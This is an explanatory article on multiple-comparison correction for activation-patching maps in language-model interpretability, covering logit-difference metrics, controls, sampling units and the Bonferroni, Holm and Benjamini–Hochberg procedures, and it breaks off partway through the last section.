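# Multiple-comparison correction for activation-patching maps

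## Activation patching and the maps it produces

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network contribute to a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The researcher then runs the network on a second input and replaces one activation with its saved value. If the output shifts toward the answer to the first input, that activation carries information the answer depends on. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, and is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention.

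Researchers usually patch every layer at every word of a sentence, one patch at a time, and draw the effects as a heatmap. They treat the brightest squares as candidates for where the computation happens. A heatmap with hundreds of squares will usually have a few bright ones by chance. Multiple-comparison correction accounts for this by raising the standard of evidence for each square according to how many squares the researcher looked at.

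### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For every token in its vocabulary it outputs a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability that this token comes next. In between, the model keeps one vector of numbers for each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, or layers. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that much of this literature studies, has 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. Each block adds to the vectors it receives:

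$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after block $l$. Attention produces $a_i^{(l)}$ and is the only step that moves information between positions. In models of this kind, it moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, produces $m_i^{(l)}$ and works on each position separately. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. The model computes its next-token logits from the residual stream at the last position after the last block.

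Each block adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so the vector after block 7 still contains most of what was there after block 6. Two neighbouring squares in a map of the residual stream are therefore almost the same measurement taken twice, which matters a good deal for the statistics.

### Three runs

Given the prompt "Then Mary and John went to the store, and John gave the bag to", a competent model continues with "Mary". If we replace "Mary" with "Anna", it continues with "Anna". Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification and often use it as a test case.

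*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the experiment into three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the Mary sentence and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Anna sentence and the researcher records only the output. "Corrupted" is just a label, since nothing is wrong with the Anna sentence. In the patched run, the model processes the Anna sentence again, but the researcher replaces the vector at one chosen layer and position with the one saved from the Mary sentence, and the model computes everything after that point from the altered state.

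Activation patching copies an activation from a donor run into a recipient run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, name the two directions "denoising" and "noising". Denoising copies from the clean run into the corrupted run to find patches that restore the clean answer. Noising copies from the corrupted run into the clean run to find patches that break the clean answer. The two directions are not symmetric and support different inferences. The examples below use denoising.

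### Logit difference and normalised recovery

Most researchers now measure the change in output with the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "Anna". Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to the alternatives for several reasons. It changes continuously, so a partial effect shows up even when the top answer stays the same. It is close to a linear function of the residual stream, whereas an increase of two logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. It also cancels any effect that raises both names' logits equally, such as that of a component that only detects that a name should come next.

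Raw logit differences vary from prompt to prompt, so researchers usually rescale them. Normalised recovery is

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that restores the full clean logit difference scores 1. If the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a patch that brings it to 1.5 has a recovery of 4.5/6, or 0.75. $R$ can exceed 1 if a patch overshoots the clean value, or fall below 0 if it pushes the output further toward "Anna".

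A patch can also get a middling recovery score by breaking the computation. If the model no longer favours either name, the logit difference is 0 and recovery is 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive and advise looking at the two logits separately.

Recovery is also unstable when its denominator is small. If the model barely distinguishes the two sentences in a pair, the clean and corrupted values nearly coincide, and dividing by their difference magnifies any small fluctuation. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, had this problem with models that score whether two passages share an author, because one of their scoring methods produces compressed scores. A single such pair can dominate the average. Suppose that in 19 of 20 pairs the denominator is 6 logits and a patch moves the output by 0.12,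 a recovery of 0.02. In the twentieth, the denominator is 0.05 and the patch moves the output by 0.5, a recovery of 10. The mean over the 20 pairs is about 0.52, which appears as a bright square on the map, although nearly all of it comes from one uninformative pair. Dividing the summed numerators by the summed denominators instead gives about 0.024.

Researchers have tried various ways round this.

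- Kulumba and colleagues moved their main figures to rank recovery, the share of cases in which the patched model still ranks the right passage above the wrong one. Such a yes-or-no score cannot explode, though it is blind to any effect too small to flip the ranking. They also patched only the cases that the clean model ranked correctly, which makes the denominator positive without making it large.
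- *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports a control experiment in plain logit units, because the clean and corrupted outputs there were nearly identical and percentages would have swung wildly.
- *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) keeps the ratio, computed per example and then averaged, on a task where the denominator averages 10 to 13 logits. That is comfortable, although an average does not rule out a few small ones.

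### From single patches to a map

The running example is the "Then Mary" sentence, which has 15 positions if each word and the comma count as one token. In a model with 12 blocks, a researcher patches the residual stream after each block at each position, which gives 12 × 15 = 180 places to patch, called cells. The researcher writes 20 prompt pairs on the same template, varying the names, the place and the object, so that the changed name is always at position 2. Each cell needs a separate patched run for each pair, so the experiment takes 3,600 patched runs and 40 unpatched ones. Averaging recovery over the 20 pairs in each cell gives a 12-by-15 grid of numbers, called the patching map.

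Nanda's *Attribution Patching* discusses a real map of this kind for GPT-2 small. The clean sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted one has "Mary" in place of the second "John". In the early layers, the bright cells are at the changed name. Around layers 7 and 8, the brightness shifts to the final token and stays there, and no position in between lights up. The map of the running example would probably have a similar shape, bright at position 2 in the lower blocks and at position 15 in the upper ones.

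A bright cell is usually taken to mean that the information distinguishing the two prompts was present at that layer and position, in a form the rest of the model could use. Nanda cautions that his map shows where the information about the second name travels, but not what the model computes with it along the way. The two ends of the path are known in advance, since the prompts differ only at the changed token and the output comes only from the last one. Some cells need no test, such as those at "Then", because that token precedes the change and patching there cannot affect the output. The map does show the depth at which the information moves between the two ends, and that it doesn't stop at any position in between. Because the two prompts share their grammar and setting, the map doesn't show how the model recognises that a name should come next.

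### Where the maps came from

The approach descends from causal mediation analysis, a method for splitting the effect of a treatment into the part that runs through some intermediate variable and the part that does not. In the textbook example, a drug for a disease causes headaches, and the aspirin that patients take for them also affects the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats components of a language model as the intermediate variables. The paper studies gender bias in GPT-2 and includes an early heatmap over all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small (a head is one of the parallel units within an attention step, 12 to a block). A few heads in the middle layers stood out, and intervening on only 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

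Vig and colleagues also ran the analysis on a randomly initialised GPT-2 small, found no such concentration, and concluded that the pattern does not arise by chance. The comparison shows that training produced the pattern, but not which of the trained model's 144 heads would stand out again on a fresh set of sentences. A test of individual cells has to address this chance variation between sets of sentences.

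Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) popularized the layer-by-position grid in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They asked where GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the vectors that enter the first block. They then restored one clean state at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Across 1,000 facts, corruption lowered this probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the single state at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points. They called this region the early site, as distinct from an unsurprising late site just before the answer. In further maps, MLPs accounted for most of the effect at the early site. From these results, they hypothesized that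 MLPs in the middle layers recall facts as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

Each cell of that map is based on 1,000 facts, so chance in the choice of prompts is a minor concern. The choice of corruption method turned out to matter more. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP part of the analysis on 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they used random noise as the corruption, a clear peak appeared around layer 16. When they instead swapped the subject for a similar one (the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower), the peak was no longer salient. Across their settings, it was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into internal states that did not occur in training, and they offer some evidence for this, but they do not call the noise-based results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, the difference was reversed.

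The choice of metric also changed where the largest effects appeared. With swapped subjects, the summed effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, and 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the logit-difference ratio fell to 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect. Probability can also hide components that make the right answer less likely, because when corruption has already cut the answer's probability to 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03.

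The sharpest peaks came from a third choice, restoring several adjacent MLP layers at once. Meng and colleagues had done this in their MLP maps, using a sliding window. Zhang and Nanda found that patching one layer at a time gave a fairly weak peak, while the sliding window gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects of the same layers patched singly.

Correcting for the number of cells doesn't fix problems caused by the choice of metric, corruption or window, because the correction treats those choices as fixed. The count must also include every cell the researcher examined. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many metrics and comparing them. This is good advice for exploration, but a researcher who draws four maps of 180 cells and publishes the sharpest needs to correct for all 720 cells.

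### Chance among 180 cells

The random variation in an activation-patching map comes from the choice of prompts, since a trained model run in the ordinary way gives the same output for the same prompt every time. If another researcher had filled the same template with other names and objects, every cell in the map would have been slightly different. Nanda gives an example of how idiosyncratic a single prompt pair can be. GPT-2 small has a built-in bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary", in a task where the whole logit difference is about 3. Normalised recovery subtracts out a constant bias like this, but not quirks that interact with the patch. Nanda's demonstration used 8 prompts, and he says that ideally one would have far more.

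Suppose that none of the 180 cells in the running example has a real average effect, and that all the variation comes from the choice of the 20 pairs. If a researcher tests each cell separately at the conventional 0.05 level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. On average, 180 × 0.05 = 9 cells would be falsely marked significant.

Informal selection rules do not correct for multiple comparisons. To avoid judging by eye, Zhang and Nanda counted an attention head as detected when its effect was at least 2 standard deviations from the mean over heads. If the effects of 144 heads were normally distributed noise, about 6 or 7 would pass. The rule can also miss weaker but real effects, because a few very strong heads inflate the standard deviation. Another common approach is to rank components by effect, but a ranking has a top entry even when none of the effects are real. In *Temporal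 Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) ranked the components of a 4-billion-parameter model by mean effect over 71 prompt pairs. They singled out the attention step of layer 24 as the only component whose noising effect exceeded 0.5. Their other methods pointed to the same layer, which gives the result some support beyond the ranking.

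The nine false cells would also tend to cluster, because neighbouring cells in the residual stream share most of their content. The average is nine however the cells depend on one another, but one set of 20 pairs might yield two stray cells, and another might yield a run of ten at a single position, in ten consecutive blocks out of the 12, which would look very much like a real site.

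## What is tested in a single cell

The model is deterministic, so if a patch raises the logit difference by 0.8 on one prompt pair, repeating the run will give exactly 0.8 again. A statistical test only makes sense for a claim about more than the pairs already run, such as the claim that this cell carries the name in sentences of this kind.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the effect of patching a component as a random variable that depends on which clean and corrupted inputs the researcher draws. They define the component's importance as the expected value of this effect over all such draws. The mean over the 20 pairs in the running example estimates that expected value, and a test concerns the expected value rather than the 20 pairs.

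### Where chance enters

The most obvious source of chance is the choice of prompts, and a second is the choice of donor. In the running example, each recipient's donor is the clean sentence it was written with, but in many experiments any prompt with a different answer could serve, and the researcher has to assign one. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) describes a careful method, a shuffle fixed before any outcomes were computed in which every example serves as donor exactly once and never to itself. An unusual donor therefore affects only one recipient, and the activations patched in are the same set as the activations they replace. The effects are still not fully independent, because each example contributes to two of them, once as donor and once as recipient.

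A third source of variation is random corruption, as in the maps by Meng and colleagues, who added noise to the subject's embeddings. Each draw of noise gives a different corrupted run. Averaging over several draws per prompt reduces this variation but doesn't determine how strong the noise should be. Méloux and colleagues varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and got different sets of important connections, with the overlap between sets varying most at an amplitude of about 0.2. The amplitude is part of the question a researcher is asking, so a test can't remove its effect by averaging.

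Some experiments score generated text rather than logits. If the model samples each word from its probabilities, the same patch on the same prompt can succeed in one attempt and fail in the next.

### The effect and its t statistic

For prompt pair $i$ and cell $c$, the effect of a denoising patch is the change in logit difference:

$$d_i(c) = LD_{\text{patched},i}(c) - LD_{\text{corrupted},i}$$

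This is the numerator of normalised recovery. A positive $d_i(c)$ means the patch moved the output toward the clean answer. Leaving out the denominator avoids the extreme values that occur when it is small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced the worst of their normalised scores to inputs on which the full model's behaviour was close to zero.

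Over $n$ pairs, the cell has a mean effect $\bar d(c)$ and a standard deviation $s(c)$. The t statistic divides the mean by its standard error, which is the amount by which the mean would typically vary from one set of $n$ pairs to another:

$$t(c) = \frac{\bar d(c)}{s(c)/\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose a cell's effects have a mean of 0.6 logits and a standard deviation of 1.2 over 20 pairs. The standard error is $1.2/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.27, and $t$ is 2.24. The p-value is about 0.04, which is the probability of getting a $t$ at least this far from zero if the true mean were zero and the effects were roughly normal.

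Another cell might have a mean of only 0.1 logits and a standard deviation of 0.1. It would look almost dark on the patching map, yet its $t$ is 4.47, because the small effect is much the same in every pair. A map of $t$ values and a map of mean effects can therefore have their brightest cells in different places. Readers need both maps to see how consistently a patch moves the output and how far it moves it.

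### Cells that are zero by construction

Some cells cannot have an effect, whatever the model has learned. In "Then Mary and John went to the store", only one token precedes the changed name, but real prompts often share a longer opening. To show how many such cells there can be, the running example from here on is "Later that same day Mary and John met, and John gave the bag to". It still has 15 positions, and the changed name is at position 5.

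Positions 1 to 4 precede the change, so their vectors are identical in the clean and corrupted runs at every depth, and patching them has no effect. This excludes 4 × 12 = 48 cells. Patches at positions 5 to 14 after block 12 also have no effect, because no attention step follows and the model's answer is computed only from the vector at position 15. This excludes 10 more cells, leaving 180 − 48 − 10 = 122 to test. In all of these, information about the changed name can reach both the patched vector and the output.

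A researcher should drop the 58 dead cells before testing. Their mean and standard deviation are both zero, so $t$ is zero divided by zero. Rounding errors can also create a spurious effect of a millionth of a logit, which produces an enormous $t$ if it always has the same sign. The dead cells are still worth running once as a check, since a visible effect at position 3 means that the patching code has a bug. Dropping them is legitimate because the reason is known before the experiment, whereas dropping cells because they turned out dark would be a form of selection.

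Which cells are dead depends on the architecture and on what the researcher measures. In an encoder, attention runs in both directions, so cells in a shared opening are not automatically dead. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) has a related case in a map that reads information out of activations instead of patching them. All of its prompts end in the same token, so the vector at that position is constant before the first block, and the read-out there is undefined. The curves therefore start at layer 1.

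One cell's result is also known in advance, but in the opposite direction. Patching position 15 after block 12 gives the model the same vector from which it computes the clean answer, so recovery is exactly 1 for every pair. The cell belongs among the 122, but we learn nothing new from its significance.

### Three null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject. When researchers mark a cell as significant, they have usually rejected the null hypothesis that its mean effect is zero. Two other claims are often closer to what they want to rule out: that an irrelevant patch would have had as large an effect, and that the effect is too small to matter.

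The **zero-effect** null hypothesis says that the true mean effect in the cell, $\mu(c)$, is exactly 0. It is the easiest to test and, in a large experiment, the least informative to reject. Apart from the dead cells, nothing in a trained network forces an effect to be exactly zero, because every block mixes its inputs and traces of the changed name end up nearly everywhere downstream. If the true mean $\mu$ is nonzero and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the expected $t$ with $n$ pairs is about $\sqrt{n}\,\mu/\sigma$, which grows in magnitude without limit as the researcher adds pairs.

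Suppose a cell has a true mean of 0.02 logits and a standard deviation of 0.2, in a task where the clean and corrupted runs differ by 6 logits. The patch then recovers a third of one percent of the behaviour. The expected $t$ is 0.45 with 20 pairs, so the cell will probably not reach significance, but it rises to 2 with 400 pairs and 10 with 10,000. A script can generate thousands of pairs from a template, so a researcher can make almost every cell with a nonzero true mean significant by adding more pairs.

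Mazaheri (2026) ran into this problem in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, a study of how the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B works out a fact, such as the language of a passage, when a question depends on it. One comparison, which involved no patching, measured how much each of 96 heads attended to the passage when the question required its language and when it did not. Over 200 passages, the difference was significant for 94 of the 96 heads, even after correction for multiple comparisons. Mazaheri called the correction uninformative there, which is reasonable because a test that nearly every head passes cannot single out a layer.

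**No better than a control.** A patch that merely breaks the computation can score a recovery of about 0.5 and so pass the test against zero, although it brought in no information about Mary. To rule this out, the researcher runs a control patch in the same cell for every pair, with effect $k_i(c)$, and tests the differences

$$e_i(c) = d_i(c) - k_i(c)$$

in place of $d_i(c)$. The null hypothesis is that their true mean is zero or less. Finding the real patch significant and the control not significant is no substitute. A $t$ of 2.2 and a $t$ of 1.9 fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold and are hardly different.

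Mazaheri gives an example of the wrong baseline producing false positives. Each prompt contained a table pairing four languages with symbols, and the model had to give the symbol for the language of the passage. A patch from a passage in another language predicted one specific wrong symbol. Comparing that symbol's rate with its rate in the clean run is misleading, because a patch that reduced the model to guessing among the four symbols would produce it 25% of the time. One of Mazaheri's runs yielded six confident false positives for this reason. Mazaheri corrected the problem by subtracting the average rate of the other wrong symbols, which guessing raises just as much.

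The choice of control determines what a rejection shows. Researchers have used several:

- *A donor without the relevant information.* *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donors that follow the same rule as the matched donor but contain different random tokens. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), the task has three variables, and donor activations at the site of one variable changed the answer only if the donor differed in that variable. A difference in either of the other two had no such effect.
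- *Another place in the network.* The symbolic-circuit study also patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, at the same positions. For a map of the residual stream, the equivalent is a patch at a random layer. It shows whether the chosen place is special, which is more than showing that it has an effect.
- *A random direction of matched size.* Here the researcher moves the recipient's vector as far as the real patch would, in a random direction. Mazaheri used a version of this control in reverse, removing one direction from an already patched vector. Removing the direction tied to the donor's language lowered the rate of predicted answers by 11 to 19 percentage points. Removing a random direction, scaled to take away the same length, changed it by about 1 point at most.

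A control also has to be able to fail. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied how models complete rhyming couplets. They took activations from a run whose first line ended in "fear", patched them into a run whose first line ended in "fright", and measured how often the second line rhymed with "fear". Patching at the rhyme word gave rates of 0.96 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.90 in Qwen3-32B. Patching in a vector of zeros, or an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather, gave rates near zero. This is good evidence against damage as an explanation, but much of its strength comes from the outcome measure, since a damaged model is very unlikely to rhyme with one particular word by accident. When the outcome is the difference between two names' logits, damage can easily look like success, so the control matters much more.

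**Below a smallest effect of interest.** The third null hypothesis says that the true mean effect is no larger than some threshold $\delta$, which the researcher chooses in advance. For effects toward the clean answer the statistic becomes

$$t_\delta(c) = \frac{\bar d(c) - \delta}{s(c)/\sqrt{n}}$$

In a task with a 6-logit gap, a researcher might ignore effects under 5% of the gap by setting $\delta$ to 0.3. The table shows the results of both tests for the two cells above and for a third, stronger one. With 20 pairs, $t_\delta$ must exceed 1.73 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

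| Mean effect | Standard deviation | $t$ against 0 | $t$ against 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.47 | −8.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 5.59 | 4.47 |

All three cells pass the test against zero, but only the last passes the test against 0.3. The cell with a mean of 0.6 may well have an effect of interest, but 20 pairs are too few to show it. More pairs would help there, but they would not help the cell with a mean of 0.1 pass unless its true effect is far larger than it appears. The practical advantage of a nonzero threshold is that extra data makes the verdicts more accurate without marking every cell with a nonzero effect as significant.

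The weakness is that the researcher has to choose $\delta$. No convention exists for patching maps, and a researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the map can include or exclude almost any cell. A researcher could defensibly base $\delta$ on the size of the control effects in a pilot experiment, or on the change needed to flip the model's answer, although the second option would be very demanding for a single cell.

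### How much effects vary

The t statistic depends on how much an effect varies from pair to pair, which Méloux and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. They patched the connections between components one at a time, on single inputs, for indirect object identification and for a date-completion task (a war that began in 1732 has to end in a later year). The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the mean effect.

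They conclude that a component's effect is volatile rather than fixed. That is right for a claim about one input. The volatility is less worrying for a test of the mean, because with a standard deviation of half the mean, 20 independent pairs give an expected $t$ of about 9. Fast gradient-based approximations to patching were more variable, and their standard deviations often exceeded the mean.

The instability becomes serious when a researcher turns the effects into a list of important components. Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and ran a gradient-based method that keeps the highest-scoring connections as a circuit. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, with one combination missing. At that value,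 two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Individual results ranged from 0.33, for an instruction-tuned Llama model on the date task, to 1.00, for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement.

Resampling with replacement is meant to imitate collecting new data, but when Méloux and colleagues built new datasets from the same generators, the average index rose from 0.56 to 0.79. Resampling may therefore overstate how much a fresh set of prompts would change the circuit. Some of the variation also comes from the gradient approximation. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, without replacement, and compared the same kind of gradient-based method with their own refined version. Circuits from the refined version overlapped as much or more across the four sets. Both methods used the same prompts, so the difference must come from the scoring.

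Selection has a similar effect when the donors change. In a second task, Mazaheri had the model track objects through a series of swaps, patched 42 components over 140 items, and measured how much each patch raised the donor's value in a read-out of a later layer. Mazaheri then repeated the experiment with three new random seeds for assigning donors to recipients. Under the four pairings, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components were significant after correction, but only 14 were significant in all four. A study with a single pairing would have reported between 7% and 64% more components than those 14.

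The excess consisted almost entirely of tiny effects. Ten of the 12 unstable components were individual heads in layer 39, with effects of 0.001 to 0.005 on the study's scale, compared with 0.035 to 0.051 for the whole residual stream at that layer. Effects near a threshold will cross it in some pairings and not in others, and the number that cross it in every pairing cannot rise as pairings are added. Large effects were much more consistent. Mazaheri separately tested the model's answers at 12 depths under three pairings and found the same significant layers each time, even though the effect at the shallowest of these layers ranged from 0.067 to 0.113.

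Mazaheri treats each pairing as a separate experiment. An alternative is to patch each recipient from several donors and average the effects for that recipient before computing $t$. This gives one map with less donor noise, but $n$ is still 140 because it adds no recipients.

### The sampling unit

The analysis so far assumes that the $n$ effects are independent. The sampling unit is the item over which the researcher wants to generalise and for which this assumption is reasonable. The prompt pair can be the sampling unit if the claim is about one template with different names filled in. But if the claim is about indirect object identification in general, pairs from one template are closer to repeated measurements of a single item, and counting them as separate observations is pseudoreplication.

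Wu and colleagues found strong evidence that a prompt's template affects which circuit is found. They identified a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts written in different templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and almost none across groups. In one case, the circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" shared only 13% of their connections, and using the first prompt's circuit on the second pushed the output toward the wrong verb form. If a task uses two different circuits, an average over templates may describe neither, so it is worth making a map for each template before combining them.

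Suppose that the 20 pairs of the running example came from 5 templates, 4 pairs to each. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the effects of two pairs from the same template, and $m$ is the number of pairs per template, the 20 pairs carry as much information about the mean as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0$ this is 20, with $\rho = 0.5$ it is 8, and with $\rho = 1$ it is 5. In the last case each template supplies the same number four times, and a t test that ignores this makes the standard error less than half what it should be. The test then raises a false alarm in about 39% of cells with no real effect instead of 5%. Over 122 such cells, that is about 48 false alarms on average instead of 6.

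The simplest fix is to average the effects within each template and run the t test on the 5 averages. This makes the threshold stricter, since with 5 observations $|t|$ has to exceed 2.78 for two-sided significance at the 0.05 level, compared with 2.09 for 20. Writing new templates helps, but writing more pairs on the same 5 hardly does when $\rho$ is high.

For example, Ma and Rui's rhyme experiment used 5 prompt pairs at each layer, with 20 completions sampled per pair, for a total of 100 completions per layer. Because the pair is the independent unit, they computed their intervals with a cluster bootstrap. They drew 5 pairs at random with replacement, kept all 20 completions of each, recomputed the rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break between the two lines at layer 33 produced the donor's rhyme at a rate of 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to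 0.78. The rates for individual pairs ran from 0.40 to 0.90.

If they had treated the 100 completions as independent, the interval would have been about 0.53 to 0.72. They make that assumption in an appendix, where they patch all layers at once and report 67% with an interval from 57% to 75%. Although the intervention is different, it uses the same 5 pairs, so that interval is probably too narrow.

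Even the cluster bootstrap gives too narrow an interval with only 5 pairs. Its 10,000 resamples contain at most 126 distinct combinations, and it doesn't account for how imprecisely 5 values estimate their own spread. A t interval on the 5 pair rates, reconstructed roughly from the published figures, would run from about 0.39 to 0.87. The main finding still holds with the wider interval, because patching the line break did almost nothing in the other models. But the bootstrap fails for the smaller Gemma models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, where its interval for the line break is 0.00 to 0.00. No completion in any of the 5 pairs had the donor's rhyme, so every resample was also zero, and the interval doesn't reflect the uncertainty about a sixth pair.

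The unit can also be larger than a prompt. A claim about what a certain kind of training produces must be tested on several trained models, not just on thousands of prompts in one. *Represented Is Not Computed* reports one of its patches in three transformers that differ only in their random seed. The patched model gave the donor's answer in 81% of cases with one seed, 79% with another and 43% with the third. The reported 95% interval for the average, 43% to 81%, runs from the lowest of the three values to the highest. A 95% percentile bootstrap over three values always returns that range.

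## Error rates for a whole map and corrections based on p-values

If none of the 122 cells in the running example had a real effect and their results were independent, separate tests at the 0.05 level would mark at least one cell as significant in 99.8% of experiments, since 1 − 0.95¹²² = 0.998. To correct for this, a researcher chooses an error rate that covers all 122 tests together and holds it at a fixed level. Two such error rates are common, and they support different statements about the map.

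### Family-wise error and false discoveries

A family is a set of tests whose error rate a researcher controls jointly. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection in the family. If a researcher holds the FWER at 0.05 and five cells pass, they can report an effect in each of the five, because at most 5% of experiments would produce a list with even one false cell.

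Weak control limits the FWER only when every null hypothesis in the family is true, while strong control limits it whichever null hypotheses are true. For example, a researcher has only weak control if they first test whether the map contains any effect and, if the test finds one, mark every cell with a p-value below 0.05. On a map with no effects, they stop after the first test 95% of the time. But a single real effect is enough to pass that test, and the procedure then doesn't limit false alarms among the other 121 cells. If none of those cells had an effect, about 6 would still be marked. The map in the running example always contains a real effect, because patching position 15 after block 12 restores the clean answer by construction, so naming particular cells requires strong control.

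Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient error rate. If $V$ of the $R$ rejections in an experiment are false, the false discovery rate is

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

so an experiment with no rejections counts as zero. A researcher who holds the FDR at 0.05 and finds 40 cells can say that the list is probably mostly right and that a couple of its cells may well be false, but can't vouch for any one of them. The 5% is also an average over repeated experiments, so a particular list can be a good deal worse. When every null hypothesis is true, any rejection at all makes $V/R$ equal to 1, and the FDR is then the same as the FWER.

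This leniency is awkward for patching maps, where some effects are obvious beforehand. In the running example, 23 of the 122 cells are at position 5 (the changed name) or position 15 (where the model answers), and the other 99 are in between. Suppose that all 23 have strong effects, that none of the 99 does, and that the 99 are independent. The standard FDR procedure, described below, then holds the FDR at about 0.04, but it still marks one false cell per map on average, and at least one in about 62% of maps. These false cells are all at the middle positions, where a discovery would be most interesting. If the researcher makes the 99 middle cells a separate family before looking at the results, the same procedure marks a false cell among them in at most 5% of maps.

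### Four procedures applied to one list

The table shows the ten smallest of 122 invented p-values and each procedure's threshold at each rank. Nine more cells have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and the other 103 have p-values above 0.05. Without correction, 19 cells would be significant at the 0.05 level.

| Rank | p-value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
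| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000410 | 0.00041 | 0.000076 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.000413 | 0.00082 | 0.000152 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.000417 | 0.00123 | 0.000228 |
| 4 | 0.00034 | 0.000420 | 0.00164 | 0.000304 |
| 5 | 0.00042 | 0.000424 | 0.00205 | 0.000381 |
| 6 | 0.00110 | 0.000427 | 0.00246 | 0.000457 |
| 7 | 0.00310 | 0.000431 | 0.00287 | 0.000533 |
| 8 | 0.00320 | 0.000435 | 0.00328 | 0.000609 |
| 9 | 0.00650 | 0.000439 | 0.00369 | 0.000685 |
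| 10 | 0.00900 | 0.000442 | 0.00410 | 0.000761 |

The Bonferroni correction sets the threshold for every cell at 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which is 0.05/122 or about 0.00041 here, and four cells pass. It gives strong control of the FWER because the probability of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate false-alarm probabilities, which is at most 122 × 0.05/122 = 0.05. With 20 independent pairs, a cell needs a $t$ of about 4.3 in either direction, compared with 2.09 for a single test. With only 5 template averages, the required $t$ rises to about 10.8, which few real effects would reach.

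Holm's procedure also gives strong control. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/122, the next with 0.05/121, and so on. The researcher stops at the first p-value above its threshold and marks every cell before it. Five cells pass, the fifth with a p-value of 0.00042, just below its threshold of 0.05/118.

Holm's growing thresholds keep the probability of any false rejection at or below 0.05. Let $m$ be the number of tests and $m_0$ the number of true null hypotheses, and suppose the first false rejection is at rank $k$. The $k-1$ cells before it all have real effects, so at least $m_0$ cells remain, counting the one at rank $k$. The threshold at that rank, $0.05/(m-k+1)$, is therefore at most $0.05/m_0$, and the probability that any true null has a p-value that small is at most 0.05. Holm's procedure never marks fewer cells than Bonferroni and needs no extra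 assumptions, so it is the better default, although the gain is small when only a few of many cells pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR. The researcher compares the $k$th smallest p-value with $k \times 0.05/122$, finds the largest $k$ that passes, and marks that cell and every cell with a smaller p-value. This marks eight cells. The seventh p-value is above its own threshold (0.0031 against 0.00287), but the researcher marks that cell because the eighth passes. A cutoff of $p$ admits at most about $122p$ false cells, so if $k$ cells pass, the estimated share of false ones is $122p/k$. The procedure uses the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below 0.05. Software often reports a q-value for each cell, the lowest FDR level at which the cell would pass.

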